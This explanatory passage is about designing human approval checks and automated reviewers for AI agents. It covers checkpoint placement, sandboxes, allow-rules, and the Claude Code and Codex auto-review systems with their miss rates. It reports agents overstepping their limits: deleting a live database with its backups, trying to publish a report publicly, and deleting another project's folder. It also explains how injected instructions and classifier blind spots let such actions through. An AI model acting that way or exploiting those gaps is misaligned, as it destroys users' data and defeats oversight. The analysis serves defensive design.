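The edit prompts take more time than they save even if they distract nobody, so the uncertainty makes no difference for them. It matters for prompts that save only slightly more time than they take. A prompt that saves a net fifth of a second on its own action is still a net loss if it causes a loss of a third of a second elsewhere. A designer who can't measure that loss has good reason to leave out such borderline prompts.

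### Where to put checks in a long task

In some tasks, each of the many steps is harmless on its own, but an early mistake spoils everything after it. An assistant that misreads the first line of a shopping list may fill the whole cart with the wrong items. Checking every step is tedious, but a user who checks only at the end may have to start again.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise three commercial agents on five tasks. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, which is how most such agents are set up to be used. The participants dealt with errors in a fairly consistent way. They *confirmed* whether the result was right and, if it wasn't, went back through the steps to *diagnose* where it first went wrong, *corrected* the agent, and waited while it *redid* the work from that point.

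Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a model that chooses the checks to minimize the total expected time. Suppose the user knows that everything up to step *i* is right, and the next check comes after step *j*. She spends time confirming the result. If it is right, she continues from step *j*. If the first error was at step *m*, she spends time on diagnosis, correction and redoing, and continues from the last good step, *m* − 1. In symbols:

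*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [diagnose + correct + redo + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. Diagnosis covers the steps from *i* + 1 to *m*, and redoing covers those from *m* to *j*. *V*(*k*) is the expected time from step *k* onward if every later check is in the best place. Because *V* depends on later steps, the program starts with the last step, where there is always a check, and works backward.

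Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, which the agent gets right with probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Solving the equation gives these expected times, leaving out the agent's first run and the time spent explaining corrections:

| Where the user checks | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Only after step 5 | 9.7 units |
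| After every step | 9.0 units |
| After steps 2 and 5 | 7.5 units |

The first two steps are the least reliable, and there is only a 49% chance that both are right, so it helps to check them before building on them. The best place for the next check depends on what the user finds. If step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong, it is after step 3. If all five steps were 99% reliable, a single check at the end would be best.

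In the test, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task with checks where the model put them and with only one check at the end. The model's checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

The extra checks cut the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Every run in the comparison contained an error, although by the model's figures about a third of runs would have none. The extra checks only add time to error-free runs, so the average saving in practice would be smaller, and it would shrink further as agents became more reliable.

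Two of the model's assumptions matter more when actions are dangerous. The first is that the user's check is always right, so she never looks for errors before the last point she approved. In the preliminary study, people missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The second is that the agent can redo any step, but it can't redo a payment or a sent email. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions add mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. An agent could then use the model for repeatable steps and always stop for a check before any others.

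The model can update its estimate of the agent's accuracy as the user accepts or corrects steps, but this makes the first assumption riskier. If 10% of steps are wrong and the user catches 60% of those, the estimated error rate will settle near 6%. The model will then schedule fewer checks than it should, because the user missed errors at earlier checks.

### Choosing by stakes, frequency and reversibility

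Frequency affects both sides of the value formula. A prompt that appears more often takes more time in total, and its catch rate may fall. Reversibility affects the loss. If *r* is the chance that someone notices a harmful action in time to undo it, then:

*L* = *r* × (cost of undoing it) + (1 − *r*) × (full loss)

Suppose the database has a backup that takes an hour to restore, and there is a 90% chance that someone notices the deletion while the backup still exists. The expected loss from a harmful deletion then falls from 40 hours to 4.9, a bigger benefit than the typed confirmation provides. The confirmation still saves time on average, but only 23 seconds instead of 402, and it loses time if it catches only 15% of harmful deletions.

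The table below gives one suitable checkpoint for each combination of stakes and frequency, with examples from the business owner's assistant. "Rare" means a few times a week at most, and "frequent" means many times a day.

| Stakes and reversibility | Rare | Frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, easy to undo | Passive indicator (moving a folder) | Log entry (editing a spreadsheet with saved versions) |
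| Low stakes, hard to undo | Yes/no prompt (declining an invitation) | Delayed execution with undo (routine replies) |
| High stakes, easy to undo | Review screen (replacing the online price list) | Preview of the change (daily price updates) |
| High stakes, hard to undo | Typed confirmation (deleting the customer database) | Hard stop above a set limit (paying suppliers) |

These choices follow from the formula and the experiments on individual checkpoints, but nobody has tested the table as a whole. The line between rare and frequent is a judgement, because no experiment has shown how many prompts it takes for people to stop reading them. A mistake counts as "easy to undo" only if someone will probably notice it in time. For example, a wrong price is easy to fix only before customers order at it.

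*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sets out a simpler scheme. An agent can read data without approval, needs one person's approval for low-risk changes, and needs stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The document warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals", but its rule for low-risk changes could have much the same effect, since an agent that edits files 200 times a day would need 200 approvals. The rule for reading data is also too permissive for files that contain passwords.

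### Frequent actions with high stakes

Supplier payments are the hardest case in the table. Each one is risky enough to deserve a check, but there are so many that the owner may stop paying attention. Suppose the assistant makes 50 payments a day, one in 500 is wrong, and a wrong one costs ten hours to sort out. The expected loss is 72 seconds per payment. With invented costs and catch rates, two checkpoints compare as follows:

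| | Yes/no prompt | Enter the amount from the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Time per payment | 3 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Catch rate after many repetitions | 15% | 60% |
| Value per payment | +7.8 seconds | +23.2 seconds |
| Time per day | 2.5 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Wrong payments that get through | One every 12 working days | One every 25 working days |

Entering the amount is the better of the two, but it still lets through 40% of the wrong payments, so a better prompt is not enough for this kind of action.

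A hard stop can block any payment above a set amount, which limits the size of a mistake but not the number of small ones. Holding all payments until the evening makes them reversible for a few hours. The owner could then review the day's list at once, although a long list has the same problem as the 711 warnings at Citigroup. The owner can also limit prompts to certain payments, such as those to new suppliers or for amounts that don't match an invoice, so that the prompts are rare enough to get attention.

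It can be hard to prove that a check on a frequent, high-stakes action is worth the time it takes. The hospital dialog took 1.5 hours of doctors' time for each wrong-patient order it prevented, which was worthwhile if the average wrong-patient order was worse than losing that much time. But the count included only orders that staff had corrected themselves, so most of them probably did little harm.

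### When the risk depends on the context

An agent's software can't place an action in the table by type alone, since even a click can confirm a deletion. Chen and colleagues explain that a typed command gives more direct power over files and networks than a click, and that one command may replace many clicks. But commands are often easier to inspect afterwards. Two agents that can do the same tasks may therefore differ greatly in how much damage one mistake does and how easily someone can reverse it.

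The AWS guidance recommends combining fixed facts about an action, such as its type and the data it affects, with facts about the particular request, such as the time of day, its origin and any recent unusual activity. A payment to a new account at three in the morning would then get a stricter check than the monthly rent.

A language model could assess the context in more detail, such as by detecting that an attachment contains data the user wanted to keep private. AWS warns against relying on a model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent, since hidden instructions in an email could cause it to classify a dangerous request as safe. AWS recommends that fixed rules make the final decision, with a model's assessment as an optional addition. But fixed rules miss dangers nobody wrote a rule for. One compromise would be to let the model make a check stricter but never looser. An attacker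 who manipulated the model could then cause unnecessary prompts but could not remove a necessary one.

Users' sense of the risk isn't a reliable substitute. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, participants wanted few checks on online shopping because it seemed trivial, then became frustrated when the agent got it wrong. They were judging how much the task mattered (*L* in the formula) but had little idea of *p*.

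### Prompts that adapt to the user

Since 2020, Google's Chrome browser has used permission prompts that adapt to the user and the website. Requests from websites to send notifications, such as news alerts, made up 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues (2021) studied more than 800 million of these requests in *“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome*. Users granted 10% of them on computers and 21% on Android phones.

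Google's remedy was a quiet version of the request, a small crossed-out bell that the user can ignore or click to allow notifications. In early tests that showed it to everyone in a group, the share of requests granted fell by 79% to 98%, depending on the design. Many people who would have said yes evidently didn't notice the bell or didn't bother with it. Chrome therefore used the quiet version only on sites whose requests most people refused, for users who had refused three in a row within 28 days, and for anyone who chose it in the settings.

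*Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with more than 40 million users that compared this selective system with the ordinary prompts. Under the selective system, users' average refusal rate fell by 22.5% on computers and 30% on Android, while their approval rate fell by only 3.7% and 5%. Most people who wanted notifications still got them, and everyone else was interrupted less often.

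On a site with a bad record, Chrome still showed 30% of visitors the ordinary prompt, and their answers indicated whether the site had improved enough to come off the list. An agent that stopped asking about some kinds of action could check that decision in the same way, by still asking about a random few.

The first version affected few requests, so Google replaced the rule about three refusals with a machine-learning model that predicts whether a user will say no. By June 2023, Chrome was using the model for 43% of notification requests on computers and made 96% of those requests quiet. Harbach and colleagues report that more than 99% of the model's predictions of refusal were correct. That figure is hard to interpret, because making a request quiet also makes people less likely to grant it. In a survey of 13,100 users, 84% found the quiet requests at least moderately helpful, and 10% were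 very or extremely uneasy about them.

This system adapts to how likely the user is to refuse, but not to the stakes. That is fairly safe for notifications, because a user who overlooks the bell refuses by default and misses only some news alerts. An AI agent could safely make the same kind of quiet request for something optional, such as access to the owner's calendar.

Skipping prompts that the user will probably approve is much riskier, because the action then goes ahead. Accuracy is also a poor measure of such a system. If users approve 97% of requests, a program that always predicts approval is right 97% of the time but never stops a harmful action. An adaptive system for agents would have to predict whether an action is harmful, rather than whether the user will approve it, and harmful actions are too rare and too often unnoticed to provide much training data.

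### Matching the warning to the hazard

Once the software has chosen a checkpoint, the checkpoint's wording and icon should show the user how serious the request is. Researchers who study warnings call this *hazard matching*, meaning that the severity a warning suggests should match the actual danger.

In *Signal Words and Signal Icons in Application Control and Information Technology Exception Messages*, Amer and Maris (2006) showed 316 participants error messages with different combinations of signal words and icons, and asked how severe a computer problem each one suggested. Designers can use such ratings to pick a word and icon for each level of danger instead of relying on their own sense of what sounds serious. The ratings measure what people think a message means, but people may rate a message as severe and still click through it when they are busy.

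An agent can overstate risk by labeling every request "Warning", or understate it by asking permission to delete the customer database in the same plain box it uses to ask about listing a folder.

Matching prompts to hazards also requires software that can identify the hazard. A reassuring label on a dangerous request is probably worse than no label, because it gives the owner a reason not to look. When the software can't determine what a command will do, as with "python3 setup.py", the prompt should label the risk as unknown instead of using the mildest label.

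## Removing routine actions from the approval queue

A designer who removes an approval prompt because it takes more time than it saves still needs some protection against the occasional bad action. The table lists the main alternatives.

| Alternative | What it relies on | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and version history | Someone notices the mistake while the old version still exists | The action affects other people, or destroys the saved versions too |
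| Sandbox | Limits that fit the task | Useful work needs more access, so people loosen the limits |
| Allow-rule | A rule that covers only what the user had in mind | It also covers actions she never considered |
| Approval of a whole plan | A specific plan that the agent follows | The agent runs into a problem and departs from the plan |
| Automated reviewer | Software that recognizes both danger and consent | It mistakes a vague request for permission |

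### Undo and version history

Undo suits frequent actions that are nearly always right, because it takes up the user's time only when something has gone wrong. An approval prompt interrupts the user on every action. If an assistant edits an invoice spreadsheet 200 times a day, the software can save a version before each edit, and the user can ignore the saved versions until a total looks odd.

Software can restore only what it has saved. Programmers keep old versions of their code in a system called Git, but one common Git command discards any work they haven't yet recorded there. Anthropic now gives Claude Code's automated reviewer a list of unrecorded changes before it decides whether to allow such a command. Restoring an old version can also lose good work. If the owner discovers on Friday that an edit on Monday was wrong, restoring the version from before that edit also discards the correct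 edits made since.

Backups protect against an agent's mistakes only if the agent can't delete them. Li and colleagues mention a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and all its backups in a single request.

Undo doesn't work once someone else has the result. The owner can delete a sent email from her own folder, but the supplier may already have read it. She can ask for a payment back, but the recipient or the bank has to cooperate. If the assistant leaks a password, she can limit the damage by changing it, but she can't do the same for a leaked customer list.

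The scale that Anthropic used to grade harm in real sessions runs from 0 for a fully reversible action within the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Before removing the approval prompt for any action, a designer can likewise check whether the user can reverse the action and whether its effects stay on her machine.

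### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what an action can do, so nobody has to judge the action in advance. This is useful for commands like "python3 setup.py", because the limits apply whatever the script contains.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox in Claude Code. The operating system lets commands change files only in the project folder, and a separate program lets them connect only to approved websites. Commands that stay within these limits run without a prompt, and Claude Code notifies the user when one tries to go beyond them. The sandbox needs both limits because a hijacked agent with open internet access could send out the user's private keys, and one with free access to files could break out of the sandbox and reach the internet.

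In the same post, Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal usage, but it doesn't say how many people or tasks it measured or how it made the comparison. Much of a programmer's work stays inside one folder, so the reduction would probably be smaller for an assistant that mostly handles mail and payments. The figure also doesn't show whether sandboxing reduced accidents.

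The main drawback of sandboxing is the configuration it requires. Anthropic itself calls it "high-maintenance", because someone has to set up each new capability, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent Codex starts with network access off and can usually touch only the current workspace. For its own staff, OpenAI adds a list of development folders, allows the websites it expects Codex to need, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A developer without a security team has to make these choices herself. If she approves each new site separately, the prompts return, and if she allows the whole internet to avoid them, she loses half the protection.

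Configuration mistakes can be serious. Wang and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database because its sandbox gave it write access to live systems during development work. Even a short list of approved websites can permit more than the user intended, since the agent can use every function those sites offer.

Anthropic chose a stricter boundary for office workers. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that people who don't program can't be expected to judge a command, so Claude Cowork runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system. The user chooses which folders it can reach and can let it change files but not delete them. In the original design, though, Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and companies' security software couldn't monitor what happened inside.

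A sandbox can't contain the business owner's riskiest actions, because an assistant that answers and pays suppliers needs access to the real mailbox and bank account.

### Allow-rules and limited permissions

A user who clicks "always allow" is usually thinking of the current action, but the rule also applies to later ones. Wang and colleagues point out that permissions granted this way only widen, because nothing prompts the user to narrow them. A developer who adds one rule a week has about fifty after a year, all still in effect.

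Broad auto-approval rules are common among Claude Code's users, as described earlier, and OpenAI found that some of its own staff use them too. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", and that one person's settings always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its protections off.

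Tying an approval rule to a folder may not help. Li and colleagues explain that a Claude Code rule for one project controls where the agent can use a tool without asking, but doesn't limit what the tool can reach.

ConLeash, a system for granting narrower permissions, describes each request by what it reads, where the result goes, how sensitive the data is and what the action changes. If an earlier permission covers all of this, the request goes ahead without a prompt. If the request breaks a rule the user has written, such as never sending files outside the project to strangers, ConLeash blocks it. Otherwise it asks the user.

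In the 16-person trial, each participant did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. They chose a standing permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. ConLeash could then let 41.9% of the agent's requests through without a prompt. Thirteen of the 16 had said beforehand that they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts. A narrow permission serves that purpose nearly as well and allows less damage if the agent later goes wrong. Participants also wrote 48 rules in plain language, of which 45 worked and three were too vague, like "don't touch my photos".

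Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. By their definition, 291 of the 1,435 requests went beyond what the user had already permitted. ConLeash flagged 278 of these, Claude Code's auto mode flagged 6, and ordinary "always allow" rules flagged none. Auto mode is designed to flag harmful actions, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A request can exceed an earlier permission without doing harm, so the 285 that auto mode let through weren't necessarily dangerous. But one of them deleted a folder in a different project from the one the agent was working on.

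About one request in five went beyond earlier permissions, so requiring approval for all of them would still interrupt people often. ConLeash also doesn't yet support time limits such as "allow for today", which would be a simple way to keep old permissions from piling up.

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for Codex users, recommends narrow rules, such as allowing "cargo test" rather than every command that starts with "python". That is good advice, but "cargo test" runs whatever the project's tests contain, so the rule is safe only if the project's code is safe.

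### Approving a whole plan

An agent can also list the steps it intends to take and ask for approval once. The user sees how the steps fit together and can object before any work is done. This may be part of why Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single requests.

The plan has to be specific. "Pay the outstanding invoices" leaves the recipients and amounts open. If the plan lists four payments with names and amounts, the software can compare each payment with the list and block any that doesn't match. Without this check, nothing prevents the agent from departing from the plan, as OpenClaw did from Yue's instruction.

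Even a specific plan can't cover every step that becomes necessary as the work goes on. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A user who had approved "upload the report" would not have expected that. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. An agent working from an approved plan should likewise check with the user before departing from it, at least when the new step is hard to undo.

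### How automated reviewers work

Claude Code's auto mode handles each action in this order:

1. If the action only reads or searches, or one of the user's narrow allow-rules covers it, it runs. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to allow almost any command.
2. If the action edits a file inside the project folder, it runs, because the user can review the edit later in the version history.
3. Everything else goes to a *classifier*, here a language model that decides whether to block the action. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
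4. If the quick answer is to block, the model looks at the same information again, reasons through it and makes the final decision.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and has to find a safer way, without working around the block.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. If no user is present, it stops.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it toward approval. It also doesn't read the contents of files or web pages, because hostile instructions usually arrive that way. A separate program scans that content for such instructions. These exclusions leave the classifier with less context. If the agent tries to cancel a particular job, for instance, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the job's name or guessed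 it.

In March 2026, Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreach missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreach could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for software to detect.

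In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat an instruction to "clean up" a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

Because overreach is rare, most blocks may still be mistakes. If 10 of 10,000 actions are overreach, auto mode would block about 8 of them, along with 40 harmless actions. But the agent responds to most of these false alarms by trying another approach, so the user never sees them.

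When auto mode first appeared, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. Anthropic later had outside testers attack auto mode and strengthened it in response, but some attacks still succeeded. Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* that auto mode became the default in Claude Code on 14 August 2026. The change applied to new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on those plans in most of its other Claude apps the following week. Automated review is therefore spreading from programmers to people like the business owner.

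OpenAI released its own version, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. It reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way in 4 of those 7 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3, so the user saw 3 prompts instead of 720.

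OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's, including the agent's messages and the results of its actions. This gives it more context but also exposes it to more misleading text. It interrupts the agent after three rejections in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a rejected action for one more try, but the reviewer can reject it again.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests and rejected 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. The 90.3% figure isn't comparable with the 83% for Anthropic's auto mode, because each company wrote its own test and Anthropic used real cases.

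### A check the user cannot easily inspect

Critics object that automated review replaces a weak human check with a fallible one that the user can't easily inspect or control. When the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, Michael and Roesner found signs that a model had approved the action without telling the user. The user could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely. Codex had a visible switch for Auto-review, which was off by default when they tested it, but the switch applied to every tool in the session. Users of both coding agents can read the reviewer's default rules, but they can't predict from those rules how a model will judge a particular action.

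Wang and colleagues add that no model has access to a preference the user never expressed, and that text which misleads the agent may mislead the reviewer too. They also found that in April 2026 none of the 21 products they studied relied on a model alone to decide what was safe, and took this as a sign that people are more reliable. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic has made automated review its default, although a company's choice of default is poor evidence of safety whichever it chooses.

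Defenders argue that auto mode should be compared with what people actually catch. In Anthropic's test, it blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while people stopped 13.6%. This argument is strong for users who approve almost everything but weaker for careful ones. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

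To follow that advice, the user has to remember to switch modes at the right moment. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed some of Anthropic's customers for *Running auto mode in production*. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking each action by hand when he works on live systems. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode never to approve messages to other people, which is safer than switching by hand because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic chose which customers to feature, so their habits may not be typical.

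### Whether people read the prompts that remain

Removing harmless requests makes each remaining request more likely to be harmful. If 1 request in 100 is harmful and a sandbox removes 84 harmless ones, the user sees 1 harmful request in 16. The research on rare errors suggests that she would be quicker to suspect a problem. Less repetition would also help her stay attentive.

There is little direct evidence that people catch more problems when software handles the routine requests, and no one seems to have tested this over weeks of use. In Yan's short experiment, people who saw about half as many prompts spent longer on each but did not stop more overreach. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so removing later prompts would probably not be enough.

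The remaining prompts may also be harder to answer. Vorwerck reports that with auto mode Claude works nine times longer between interruptions, so a user may be doing something else and have lost track of what the agent is doing. She may also assume the software has already stopped anything dangerous. When auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks, the next prompt should show her what the reviewer blocked and why, because otherwise it looks like any other request.
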